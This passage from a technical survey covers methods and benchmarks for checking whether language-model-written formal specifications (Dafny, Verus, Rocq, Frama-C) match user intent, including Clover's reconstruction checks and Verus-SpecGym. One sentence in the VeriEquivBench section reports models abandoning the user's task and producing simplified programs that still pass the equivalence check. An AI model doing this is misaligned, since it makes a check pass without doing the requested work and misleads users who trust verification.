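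Of the 70 incorrect playbooks Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under some extra assumption. The copying request accounts for 49 of these, and without that request Astrogator would have rejected almost 98% of incorrect playbooks. Another five of the 61 created a directory and gave it to a user who didn't exist.

In the experiment, every match counted as an acceptance, whatever its list of assumptions said. If users had read the lists and rejected all 61 of these playbooks, about 97% of the accepted ones would have been correct. That is a best case, because real users would miss some bad assumptions and might also reject harmless ones.

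### How readable the queries are

Seven more of the wrongly accepted playbooks did something extra that the user wouldn't have wanted. One request was to create a file if it didn't already exist, but some playbooks overwrote an existing file. Another was to restart a machine if necessary, but some playbooks always restarted it.

Astrogator's verifier allowed this because it interprets `if file foo not exists then create file foo` as requiring nothing when the file exists, so overwriting the file is merely an additional action. Most people would read the query as an instruction to leave an existing file alone. The designers suggest treating such queries as if they also prohibited changes when the condition is false, which would remove all seven errors.

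The copying query has a similar weakness. It names two paths but no machines, so it is as ambiguous to a reader as the original request, even though the verifier gives it one definite meaning. A user who wanted to copy the file from the controller would probably confirm it too. The language has the words "remote" and "controller", and some other queries use them, but the designers left them out of this one.

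Readers can therefore miss a misunderstanding in a formal language that resembles English, whereas an unfamiliar notation would at least make them stop and think. The experiment included no users, so it is unknown how often this happens. In the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect Python assertions. People may do better with Astrogator's queries.

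### The price of a narrow language

Critics usually object that languages like this one are readable only because they cover so little. Astrogator's query language deals mainly with files, software packages and users. The requests in the experiment were also small. The designers' own solutions needed 1.67 Ansible tasks on average and at most four.

Extending the coverage takes a lot of manual work, because each Ansible module needs a description of its effects in a special notation. The designers couldn't extract these descriptions automatically, because the documentation gives important details only in prose and the modules' source code is too complex. The knowledge base also needs an entry for every package and file that users might mention. Even then, the verifier rejects any playbook that runs shell commands, which can do almost anything, and 130 of the playbooks ran them despite an instruction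 in the prompt not to.

Simplified descriptions can also cause errors. Astrogator records the users on a machine as a separate list, so it doesn't recognise that a playbook adds a user if the playbook does so by editing the file `/etc/passwd` directly. It also treats two names for the same file as two files.

The designers accept much of the objection. They expect the approach to work for other specialised languages and perhaps for shell scripts, but they think a readable query language for Python or C would either leave out much of what people want to say or be full of low-level detail.

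The results suggest that Astrogator's narrow coverage is less dangerous than the looseness of its queries. Unsupported features and missing knowledge mostly made it reject good playbooks, which wastes the user's time. Nearly all the bad playbooks it accepted got through because the queries allowed extra assumptions and actions, and a larger vocabulary would not have stopped them.

### Expecto: a broader language

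*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) is designed for much wider coverage. It translates descriptions of programming problems into an extension of Dafny's specification language, which can express conditions on lists, numbers and text. Its main addition is a way to leave part of a specification in ordinary language until the model reaches that part.

One example concerns a rectangular depot with walls in some of its cells. A bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column, and the program has to decide whether a single bomb can destroy every wall and, if so, where to put it. A language model first writes the top level of the specification. If the program outputs "possible", the position it gives must satisfy two conditions, `ValidPos` (the position is inside the depot) and `WipesAll` (a bomb there destroys every wall). If it outputs "impossible", no valid position may satisfy `WipesAll`. Both conditions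 start as English descriptions, which the model then formalises one at a time, adding smaller conditions where needed.

This order lets Expecto find mistakes early. The problem comes with an example in which the depot is a single cell containing a wall, and the correct answer is to put the bomb at row 1, column 1. Suppose the model counts rows and columns from 0, as programmers usually do, and defines a valid position by $0 \le x < n$ and $0 \le y < m$. For the example, the specification then requires

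$$(0 \le 1 < 1) \land (0 \le 1 < 1) \land \text{WipesAll}(1, 1, \ldots).$$

The first two parts are false, so the whole condition is false whatever `WipesAll` means. A solver detects this before the model has formalised `WipesAll`, and Expecto prompts the model to try again.

Using GPT-4.1-mini, Lee and Heo compared Expecto with the postcondition prompts of Endres and colleagues, and with a simpler version of Expecto that wrote each specification in a single step. On an extended version of HumanEval, Expecto produced 20% to 39% more correct specifications than the alternatives, and on harder problems from programming competitions, up to 2.81 times as many. On Defects4J, the collection of bugs from Java projects, it produced 3 to 7 times as many correct specifications that detected a bug.

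The standard for "correct" was fairly low. On the programming problems, a specification had to accept every correct output in the test data but only had to reject more than half of the incorrect ones. The researchers made the incorrect outputs by shuffling correct outputs among different inputs, and many of these are probably easier to reject than the nearly correct outputs a faulty program would produce. Expecto also checked its drafts against three correct examples per problem. Its simpler version did not, so part of Expecto's advantage may come from the examples. Lee and Heo acknowledge that a specification that agrees with the examples can still be wrong elsewhere.

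They argue that users can easily compare the result with what they meant, since each condition is short and has a descriptive name. This is plausible, but their experiments measure agreement with test data, not whether people can spot errors. Even experts miss errors in Dafny specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the shared elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, but an automated check found that it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty result satisfied it.

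### 3DGen: a narrow language that is complete

3DGen, which compiles network parsers directly from specifications, has a narrow language like Astrogator's, but its specifications leave no behaviour open. Astrogator's queries could also be a starting point for generating playbooks, as its designers note, but a person or program would still have to make the choices the queries leave open.

*3DGen* (2024) uses example packets rather than a reader to find places where a specification gets the standard wrong. It alternates between prompting a language model for a new specification, which must pass a syntax and type check, and generating new packets from the specifications it already has. A separate implementation labels each packet as valid or invalid, and 3DGen keeps only specifications that agree with all the labels.

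For example, if the model misreads a field's permitted length, testing a packet with the disputed length can reveal the error without anyone reading the specification. This requires an implementation that labels packets correctly. One may well exist for an established network format, but usually only the user can supply the labels for a new request to copy a file or install a package.

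## Checking code, documentation and specification against each other (Clover)

Clover, a system from Stanford University and VMware Research, checks whether a program's code, formal specification and *docstring* agree. A docstring is a comment that describes in ordinary language what a function does. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) replaces the question "is this program correct?" with "are these three accounts consistent?", which a program verifier and a language model can largely answer between them. Unlike 3DGen, the system doesn't need a second implementation to label example packets, and unlike TiCoder, it doesn't need a user to answer questions.

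Clover is meant to expose a mistake in the code, documentation or specification as a conflict with the other two. For this to work, each of the three has to be precise enough to determine a single output for every input. A description of removing duplicates that leaves the order open is therefore out of scope, even if the user doesn't care about the order.

### The six checks

Clover compares the code, documentation and specification in pairs, checking each pair in both directions, for six checks in total. In one check, Dafny proves that the code meets the specification. The other five are *reconstruction tests*. A language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) sees only one of the three and writes another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original version.

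| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the specification |
| Specification | Code | Runs the new and old code on five inputs |
| Docstring | Code | Runs the new and old code on five inputs |
| Docstring | Specification | Dafny tries to prove the new and old specifications equivalent |
| Specification | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts describe the same behaviour |
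| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts describe the same behaviour |

A program has to pass all six checks. The comparisons they use differ a lot in strength. Dafny accepts two specifications only if they are equivalent, though it sometimes fails to prove an equivalence that holds. Running two versions of the code on five inputs can miss a difference between them. GPT-4's comparison of docstrings was the weakest, because it caught contradictions but often missed omissions.

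### A function with a missing postcondition

Sun and colleagues' running example returns the largest number in an array. The version here has different variable names and omits the loop invariants, which are facts about each pass through the loop that Dafny needs for its proof.

```dafny
// Returns the maximum value best present in the array nums.
method findMax(nums: array<int>) returns (best: int)
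  requires nums.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < nums.Length ==> nums[i] <= best
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < nums.Length && nums[i] == best
{
  best := nums[0];
  var next := 1;
  while next < nums.Length {
    if best < nums[next] { best := nums[next]; }
    next := next + 1;
  }
}
```

Without the second `ensures` line, the specification is too weak. For the array `[3, 5]`, it would accept 5, but also 6 or 100.

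Dafny still verifies the code, since the maximum is at least as large as every element. The two checks between code and docstring should also pass, because neither the code nor the docstring has changed.

In the specification-to-code check, GPT-4 sees the method under the name `foo`, because a descriptive name would reveal what the method should do. GPT-4's code may still return the maximum, since that is the obvious way to satisfy the one remaining postcondition, and then this check passes too. In the specification-to-docstring check, GPT-4 will probably write something like "returns a number at least as large as every element". This omits the requirement that the number be in the array, and GPT-4 tended to overlook this kind of omission when comparing texts.

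The docstring-to-specification check catches the fault. GPT-4 wrote both postconditions from the docstring above. Dafny can't prove the pair equivalent to the one remaining postcondition, because 6 satisfies that one but not the pair, so Clover rejects the program.

This pattern held across the benchmark. The docstring-to-specification check rejected all 60 programs with weakened specifications, even when GPT-4 had ten attempts to produce a match. The specification-to-code check rejected 16, and the specification-to-docstring check rejected 13.

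### Results from 2023 and 2024

Sun and colleagues tested the system on CloverBench, a set they wrote of 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and four faulty ones. Dafny verifies all the faulty versions, so verification alone would not have caught them.

| Version (60 of each) | Accepted with one attempt per check | Accepted with up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 (75%) | 52 (87%) |
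| Docstring changed | 0 | 0 |
| Specification weakened | 0 | 0 |
| Specification and docstring both weakened | 0 | 0 |
| Code and specification both changed | 0 | 0 |

Most of the correct programs that Clover rejected failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, a weakness of models at that time. Clover rejected every faulty program only by combining its checks. When the specification and docstring were both weakened, the best single check rejected only 43 of 60 programs with ten attempts.

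Clover also found real mistakes in a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python by hand. Of the 33 it could handle, it rejected nine, and six of those were wrong. In one of the six, the docstring allowed empty arrays but the precondition excluded them. Sun and colleagues judged the 24 accepted programs to be correct. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) later found ambiguous specifications or faulty code in nine more of the 50, though some of these may be among the 17 that Clover couldn't handle.

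### Why agreement should be evidence of correctness

Sun and colleagues give a theoretical argument for a single reconstruction test. Take a docstring $x$ and a specification $y$. The model translates $x$ into a specification $y'$, and the test accepts if $y'$ is equivalent to $y$. The argument has five premises:

1. A docstring is consistent with only one specification, counting equivalent specifications as one.
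2. The comparison of $y'$ with $y$ is never wrong.
3. For each docstring, the model has a single most likely translation.
4. If $x$ and $y$ are consistent, $y$ is the most likely translation with a probability $c_1$ close to 1. If they are inconsistent, it is the most likely translation with a probability $c_0$ close to 0.
5. The model's translations are concentrated. With a probability of at least $p_c$, also close to 1, the model produces a correct most likely translation at least a share $l$ of the time (30%, for example), and produces any less likely one at most a negligible share $u$ of the time.

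It follows that

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{consistent}) \ge l\, p_c\, c_1,$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{inconsistent}) \le c_0 + (1-c_0)(1-p_c) + (1-c_0)\,p_c\,u.$$

The second bound adds up the ways a wrong $y$ can be accepted. It may be the model's most likely translation, the model's translations may be too scattered for premise 5 to hold, or the model may produce $y$ by chance.

The first bound can be low without doing much harm, because repeated attempts raise it. With $l = 0.3$ and $p_c = c_1 = 0.95$, one attempt accepts a consistent pair at least 27% of the time, and ten independent attempts raise this bound to about 88%. More attempts do not reduce $c_0$, however.

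Premise 2 clearly fails for docstrings. On its first attempt, the specification-to-docstring check accepted 30% to 40% of the mismatched pairs, depending on the kind of fault. The researchers also don't extend the argument to all six checks, because the checks aren't independent. If they were, only 59% of correct programs would have passed on the first attempt, but 75% did.

### Whether separate errors agree

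The argument depends most on $c_0$ being small, which depends on where the faults come from. Sun and colleagues made the faulty versions in CloverBench deliberately, so there was no particular reason for GPT-4 to reproduce them. In ordinary use, the generating model writes the specification, and the same model or a similar one then reconstructs it. Suppose the model misreads a docstring in the same way 80% of the time. A single attempt would then accept the wrong specification 80% of the time and the right one at most 20% of the time.

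The best evidence for Clover comes from an experiment in which GPT-4 made the errors itself. GPT-4 tried 20 times to write code and specifications from each of the 60 docstrings, and succeeded at least once for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted an incorrect one. But the docstrings were precise and described textbook functions, so there was little room for misreading.

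On harder tasks, separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers had independently written the same missile-defence program. They had coding agents write 48 versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115.

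The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three given points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. Many versions made this mistake, across different agents and languages, so comparing two of them would have shown perfect agreement.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with twelve mostly small or older models on 224 contest problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than expected by chance, and about 72% did on edge cases. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one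 model had written all five. Clover also used one model for all its reconstructions.

These experiments resemble Clover's docstring-to-code check more than its other checks, since every program came from the same text. Errors may match less often when a model translates from a specification or from code. Clover also hides the original from the model that reconstructs it, which prevents direct copying.

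Hiding the original requirement from the model that describes the specification helps catch mismatches. Amster and colleagues tested a version of the specification-to-docstring check. One of their specifications was meant to remove the first element of an array but actually dropped the last. A model that hadn't seen the requirement described it as keeping "all elements except the last one", which exposed the fault. When the describing model could see the requirement, the share of mismatches the system caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Errors also spread from code to specification when a model can see the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, errors of this kind explained 27 of the 33 GPT-5.5 specifications that let a wrong program pass.

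Hiding the original doesn't stop a model from making the same mistake again on its own, however.

### A misreading that passes every check

In the earlier remove-duplicates example, the user wants every number that appears more than once removed entirely. The generating model assumes that one copy should stay, so it writes a docstring and a specification that both call for keeping the first copy of each number, and code that does this.

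Dafny can prove that the code meets the specification. A person or model that reconstructs the code, documentation or specification from one of the others will arrive at the same behaviour, because each describes it clearly. All of the premises can hold even though this behaviour is not what the user wanted. Clover is right by its own standard to accept the code, documentation and specification, because they are consistent.

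Using the user's own words as the docstring is safer, because some of the checks then start from the request. A reconstruction that dropped every repeated number would reveal the ambiguity. But if the model tends to keep one copy, it will probably do the same in the reconstruction, and the $c_0$ problem will return. Clover's rules exclude a docstring this vague, but someone has to notice the vagueness. Using a different model for the reconstruction might help somewhat, because Nogueira and colleagues found that failures were less correlated across models, though still far from independent.

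Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that the code, documentation and specification all miss. They expected this to be rare and hadn't seen it in their experiments. However, CloverBench leaves out programs in which all three are changed, on the grounds that these would be either nonsense or correct versions of some other program. When all three share the same misreading of the user's request, the result is a correct version of some other program, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often Clover accepts such misreadings.

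### VeriEquivBench: proving that code and specification match

Zeng and colleagues replace Clover's specification-to-code check with a proof. Their *equivalence score* requires Dafny to prove that the code meets the specification and that the specification allows only the output the code produces. The score doesn't require a reference specification.

Suppose a function returns the larger of `a` and `b`, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least `a`. To test the second direction, a short Dafny program picks an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition and asserts that it equals the function's output. With `a = 1` and `b = 2`, the value could be 7 while the function returns 2. The assertion fails, and the program gets no score.

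This is stricter than comparing outputs on five inputs. Only 61% of the programs in CloverBench earned the score, although some of the others may have failed because Dafny couldn't find a proof. A program also can't earn the score if its specification deliberately allows several outputs, even when that specification is faithful.

A program and specification that misread the request in the same way, like the keep-one-copy pair, could still be scored as equivalent, because the score doesn't take the request into account. Zeng and colleagues saw models abandon the user's task and still produce equivalent pairs. On their new problems, the best rate of equivalent pairs in 2025 was 2.65%, from GPT-5 with four attempts per problem, and many of those pairs came from simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked.

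They therefore add a second step, which translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. In the experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place. A user who reads "keeps one copy of each number" has a good chance of noticing the misreading, but a model may misread the request in the same way as the first model and miss the error.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a longer loop for written rules. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compares the two formulas. According to the paper, agreement does not guarantee that the formula matches the original intent.

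### AfterVibe: rebuilding code from its description

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), from Meta, applies the reconstruction test to full coding sessions. A model reads a developer's conversation with a coding assistant, along with the resulting code, and writes a description in ordinary language. A second agent sees only that description and the project as it was before the change, and writes the code again. AfterVibe then scores the new code from 0 to 6, using tests from the session, a list of required behaviours that a model extracts separately, and an overall comparison with the original code.

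In one session, the developer was rewriting a tool that deletes leftover records. AfterVibe's description specified different codes for a failed read and a failed deletion, and the code rebuilt from it scored 6. The developer's own summary didn't mention the distinction. The agent working from that summary treated both failures alike, and its code scored 0.5.

Over 68 graded tasks, AfterVibe's descriptions averaged a score of 5.06, compared with 4.23 for the developers' summaries. In 54% of the tasks, the rebuilt code passed all three parts of the grading. Up to three rounds of revision raised the average to 5.74, but part of that gain may be luck, because AfterVibe kept the best result for each task.

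A high score shows that the description contains enough to reproduce the code, but the code may still not be what the developer wanted. Paltenghi and Chandra treat whatever the developer accepted during the session as the requirement, and they kept only tasks in which the original code passed its own tests and behaviour checks. If the assistant misread a request and the developer didn't notice, an accurate description would include the misreading, and the second agent would build the same mistake into its code.

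Paltenghi and Chandra also found a sign of correlated errors. They had the agent rebuild each task three times and measured how similar the resulting changes were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of successful attempts averaged 0.89, and pairs of failed attempts averaged 0.86. They conclude that when a description leaves something out, independent agents tend to fill the gap with the same wrong solution.

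## Testing whether a translated specification is faithful (Verus-SpecGym)

Models often misread a request in the same way, so agreement between several model-written specifications is limited evidence that any of them is faithful. Test cases from people are a more independent check. They work even before a program exists, because a postcondition only relates an input to an output, and the output doesn't have to come from a program.

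### Correct and altered outputs

In 2024, Lahiri proposed a way to do this for Dafny. Take a test with input $i$ and correct output $o$. The postcondition should accept the pair $(i, o)$, and if it doesn't, it is too strict. Lahiri's tool then alters the output in up to five ways and measures how many of the altered pairs the postcondition rejects:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of altered pairs rejected}}{\text{number of altered pairs tried}}$$

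A postcondition that accepts everything scores 0. The score is a fraction rather than a pass or fail because an altered output is sometimes still correct. For example, if order doesn't matter, a faithful postcondition has to accept both `[4,5]` and `[5,4]`.

Many Dafny postconditions contain phrases like "for every index", so the tool can't run them. Instead, it fixes the inputs, replaces the method body with a line that sets the result to the chosen output, and has Dafny try to prove the postconditions.

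The shared-elements specification mentioned earlier, which expert reviewers had rated "strong" although an empty result satisfies it, shows what this can catch. Slightly simplified, GPT-4 had written:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |common| ==> common[i] != common[j]
```

The first line requires everything in the result to occur in both arrays, and the second requires the result to have no repeats. For the arrays `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]`, the correct output is `[4,5]`. Dafny accepts it and rejects `[6]`, but it also accepts `[4]` and `[5]`, each of which leaves out a shared element. The specification scored 0.6. Replacing `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("if and only if") in the first line fixes it.

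At least two more "strong" specifications were too weak. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be no smaller than any of the differences, so a result of a million would usually satisfy it. Three other "strong" specifications rejected an output that was supposed to be correct, but the tests were at fault. In one, for example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

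Lahiri's tool handled only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Some of the others failed because the tool couldn't parse the files, which is fixable. A harder problem is that verifiers are good at general arguments but bad at working through cases. To confirm that 97 is prime, Dafny has to check every possible divisor up to 96, and it doesn't do that automatically.

The tool counts an altered output as rejected whenever Dafny can't prove that the postcondition accepts it, but the postcondition may accept it and Dafny may have failed to find a proof. Lahiri expects such failures to be rare, because the tool tries altered outputs only after Dafny has proved the correct ones, and the two proofs should be nearly the same.

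### Four groups of tests

Lahiri's method tests only postconditions. Verus-SpecGym, which Agarwal and colleagues released in May 2026, also tests preconditions, and on a larger scale. It has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. In each task, an agent reads the contest problem and fills in two Verus functions: `pre_spec`, which decides whether an input is valid, and `post_spec`, which decides whether an output is correct for a given input.

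The agent can run Verus, read its documentation and try drafts on three sample tests. It has $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The sample tests contain only inputs and outputs that the specification should accept, so the agent can't use them to tell whether its specification is too weak.

The hidden tests contain such cases. They come in four groups, one for each way a specification can go wrong. In the earlier example of finding the leftmost position of `k` in a sorted array, one test from each group is enough to expose all the faulty specifications.

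| Test | Correct verdict | Faulty specification | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input `[10,20,20,20,30]`, `k = 20` | Valid input | Precondition too strict: the array must be strictly increasing | Invalid |
| Input `[3,2,3]`, `k = 2` | Invalid input, because the array isn't sorted | Precondition too weak: only the array's length matters | Valid |
| Input `[10,20,20,20,30]`, `k = 24`, output -1 | Correct output | Postcondition too strict: the output must be a position where `k` occurs | Incorrect |
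| Input `[10,20,20,20,30]`, `k = 20`, output 3 | Incorrect output, because the leftmost 20 is at position 1 | Postcondition too weak: any position where `k` occurs will do | Correct |

The real tasks are much harder than this one. On average, each has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect outputs. A specification passes only if it classifies all of them correctly.

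### Turning formulas into programs

For each test case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case, and also that it rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust program and runs it.

The condition "for every `i` from 0 to `n - 1`, `arr[i]` differs from `k`" compiles to a loop that checks each position and returns "false" as soon as it finds `k`. A loop can easily check the 96 possible divisors of 97. It also determines whether the condition is true or false, whereas a failed proof leaves both possible.

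Verus already had a feature for compiling specifications, but it was too limited for contest problems. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to sets, maps and statements about several variables. They also dropped the proof that the compiled program matches the formula, because that proof sometimes fails even when the program is correct.

The drawback is that agents have to write specifications a computer can run. For example, a "for every" condition needs a finite range. This requirement probably makes few tasks impossible, since for at least 86% of them, one of the tested models wrote a specification that passed.

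### Where the incorrect outputs come from

Lahiri's tool makes incorrect outputs through simple changes, such as dropping an element or adding a small number. Real mistakes are often subtler. Codeforces has a supply of them because its contests let participants submit *hacks*, which are inputs designed to break a competitor's program that has already passed the official tests.

Each hack produces tests automatically. `pre_spec` should accept the hack's input if Codeforces accepts it as valid, and reject it otherwise. If the input is valid, the attacked program's output also becomes a test for `post_spec`, since Codeforces has already judged whether that output is correct. Agarwal and colleagues discard malformed hacks, such as those with a word where a number should be, because these would never reach the specification.

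The incorrect outputs therefore come from programs that people wrote, and those programs had usually passed the official tests. Hacks written by people are especially useful because, according to earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, language models struggle to find inputs that break almost-correct programs.

### How well the models did

Agarwal and colleagues tested six models. The table's middle column shows how often the specification accepted everything it should, and the last column how often it also rejected everything it should.

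| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Passes all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 24.8% | 21.5% |

These models were current in May 2026. Their successors would probably do better, particularly successors to the open models, which lost many points because their specifications didn't compile. The scores also depend on how much work a model can do for $2.50.

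The difference between the columns, almost 19 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex, is the best available measure of what the hacks add. It is inexact because some hacks are also among the cases to accept, but the cases to reject come mainly from hacks. An evaluation with only the official tests would have passed many specifications that accept wrong answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% of the easiest problems and 50% of the hardest. Results on individual problems also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the whole benchmark three times and scored between 55.9% and 57.8% each time, but it often passed different problems. It passed 75.6% of the problems at least once and only 34.8% all three times.

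This means a user who generates several specifications would often get a faithful one, but would still need some way to identify it.

### A model judging its own specifications

The obvious way to check whether a specification is faithful is to call a model again. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex each of its own 527 specifications that compiled, along with the problem text and a few official tests, and asked whether the specification was correct.

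| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judged incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 specifications that failed a test, or 26%.

Filtering with the judge still helps, since it reduced the share of faulty specifications from 36% to about 14%. That is still far too high to call a program correct because it was verified against an approved specification. A different model might judge better than the one that wrote the specification, since it may not share the same misreading, but this experiment used only one model.

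The judge rejected 26 specifications that passed the tests. Some of these rejections may be correct, because the specifications could contain errors that the tests miss.

### What the faulty specifications got wrong

The case studies by Agarwal and colleagues contain three of the four kinds of error.

Some preconditions were too weak. One problem gives the coordinates of `n` rectangles and guarantees that at least `n - 1` of them share a common point, which the program has to find. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates but left out this guarantee, so they accepted three rectangles stacked one above the other with gaps between them. This input has no correct answer, so no program could be verified against these preconditions and a faithful postcondition. This kind of error wastes effort but doesn't allow a wrong program to pass verification.

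**Some postconditions were too weak.** In another problem, the program must pair up the whole numbers from `l` to `r` so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even. For the numbers 3 to 6, it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

A third problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle, chosen so that the squared perimeter divided by the area is as small as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compares two rectangles by this measure but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle. Kimi K2.6's postcondition required only two pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted sticks of length 12 when the only lengths available were 1 and 10,000.

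In the last problem, a postcondition was too strict. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specification cut the circles into horizontal strips, sorted them, merged the overlaps and added up the lengths, with an error somewhere in these steps. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1, the second lies inside the first and the correct answer is 13, but the postcondition rejected it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed with a simpler specification that used the tallest circle in each column to determine how many points to count.

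In this last failure, Gemini's specification was in effect a second program for the task, written in logical notation and prone to the same kinds of bugs as any other code.

None of the case studies involves a precondition that is too strict, although errors of that kind can let wrong programs through.

### How a model can solve a problem and still misstate it

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had written faulty specifications because it misunderstood the problems. They took 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly and that had exactly one correct output for each input, and had it solve them in Python. It solved 153, or 82%.

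Some of the failures come from the notation, since models have presumably seen far more Python than Verus. GPT-5.3-Codex failed 245 problems, and in 54 of them its specification didn't compile. The case studies suggest some reasons for the other 191.

A program only has to find one correct answer, but a specification has to distinguish every correct answer from every incorrect one. In the pairing problem, a program can pair `l` with `l + 1`, `l + 2` with `l + 3`, and so on without computing any common factors, because two consecutive numbers never have a common factor greater than 1. The specification can't rely on this trick because other programs may pair the numbers differently, so it has to define exactly which pairs are allowed.

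A program can also rely on a promise about its input without stating it. For example, a program that looks for a point in `n - 1` rectangles can assume that such a point exists. The promise takes up only half a sentence of the problem statement, but a specification that omits it is wrong.

The feedback also differs. A buggy program usually gives a wrong answer on some sample, but a postcondition that is too weak accepts every correct sample, and the agents in Verus-SpecGym saw no incorrect ones. Showing them a few incorrect samples might have helped a good deal, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't try it.

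The 82% figure comes only from problems where the specification failed, so it doesn't show that specifications are generally harder to write than code, but it does rule out the simplest explanation of the failures.

### When every test needs a proof

Two other studies from 2026 report much lower scores, mostly because they measured differently. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on the 164 HumanEval tasks. For each task, the models received the description and a correct Python solution, and wrote a specification for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

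Rocq specifications don't have to be runnable, so to test one on a given input and output, a model had to write a proof that the specification accepts the pair, which Rocq then checked. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had done best in a comparison. Each task had about 756 correct outputs on average, plus ten incorrect ones produced by mutated versions of the Python solution.

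Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed for 28.0% of the tasks, GPT-5 for 15.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 14.6%. Three older models scored between 1% and 4%. All six date from 2025 or earlier.

The best model scored only 28% on these easy tasks, mostly because of the prover's limits. The same limits held back the specifications that Yang and colleagues wrote for all 164 tasks and had experts review. With the same prover, only 30.5% of these passed the tests with correct outputs. Errors in Rocq's strict notation also lowered the models' scores. Even Gemini's specifications failed to compile for 22% of the tasks, often because it mixed up two kinds of whole number that Rocq treats as different.

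Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a missing proof could mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover isn't good enough.

The same problem weakens the result on incorrect outputs. Every specification that passed the tests with correct outputs also passed the tests with incorrect ones, which suggests that none was too weak. But the study counted a specification as too weak only if Gemini proved that it accepted an incorrect output, and Gemini could decline to try if it thought the specification would reject the output. Gemini did have some ability to work with these specifications, since it had already completed every proof about their correct outputs. Still, the study tested only ten incorrect outputs per task.

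### When the code may be wrong

The October 2026 study *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* covers a case closer to ordinary use, in which code already exists and nobody knows whether it is right. The researchers collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all with reasoning mode off, read the problem and one program and wrote a specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

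A faithful specification should let correct programs through and stop wrong ones.

| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Wrong programs verified (of 903) | Wrong programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 235 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 219 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 222 |

With GPT-5.5's specifications, 79% of the programs that passed verification were correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's, only 47% were. The benchmark has almost two wrong programs for every correct one, and a more even mix would raise these shares, but they are still surprisingly low for a method whose main appeal is certainty.

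Of the 903 wrong programs that failed verification, only about a quarter had a specification that the researchers classified as faithful. The other specifications were wrong, didn't compile, or were too complicated to classify.

That quarter is a rough figure. To classify a specification, the researchers ran it as runtime checks on up to 40 contest tests. It counted as faithful if verification failed and the checks let through fewer than 60% of the program's wrong answers. This criterion could overcount faithful specifications, because it is lenient and ignores whether they also reject correct answers. The method could also undercount them, because it couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 of GPT-5.5's specifications faithful, and the automatic method found seven.

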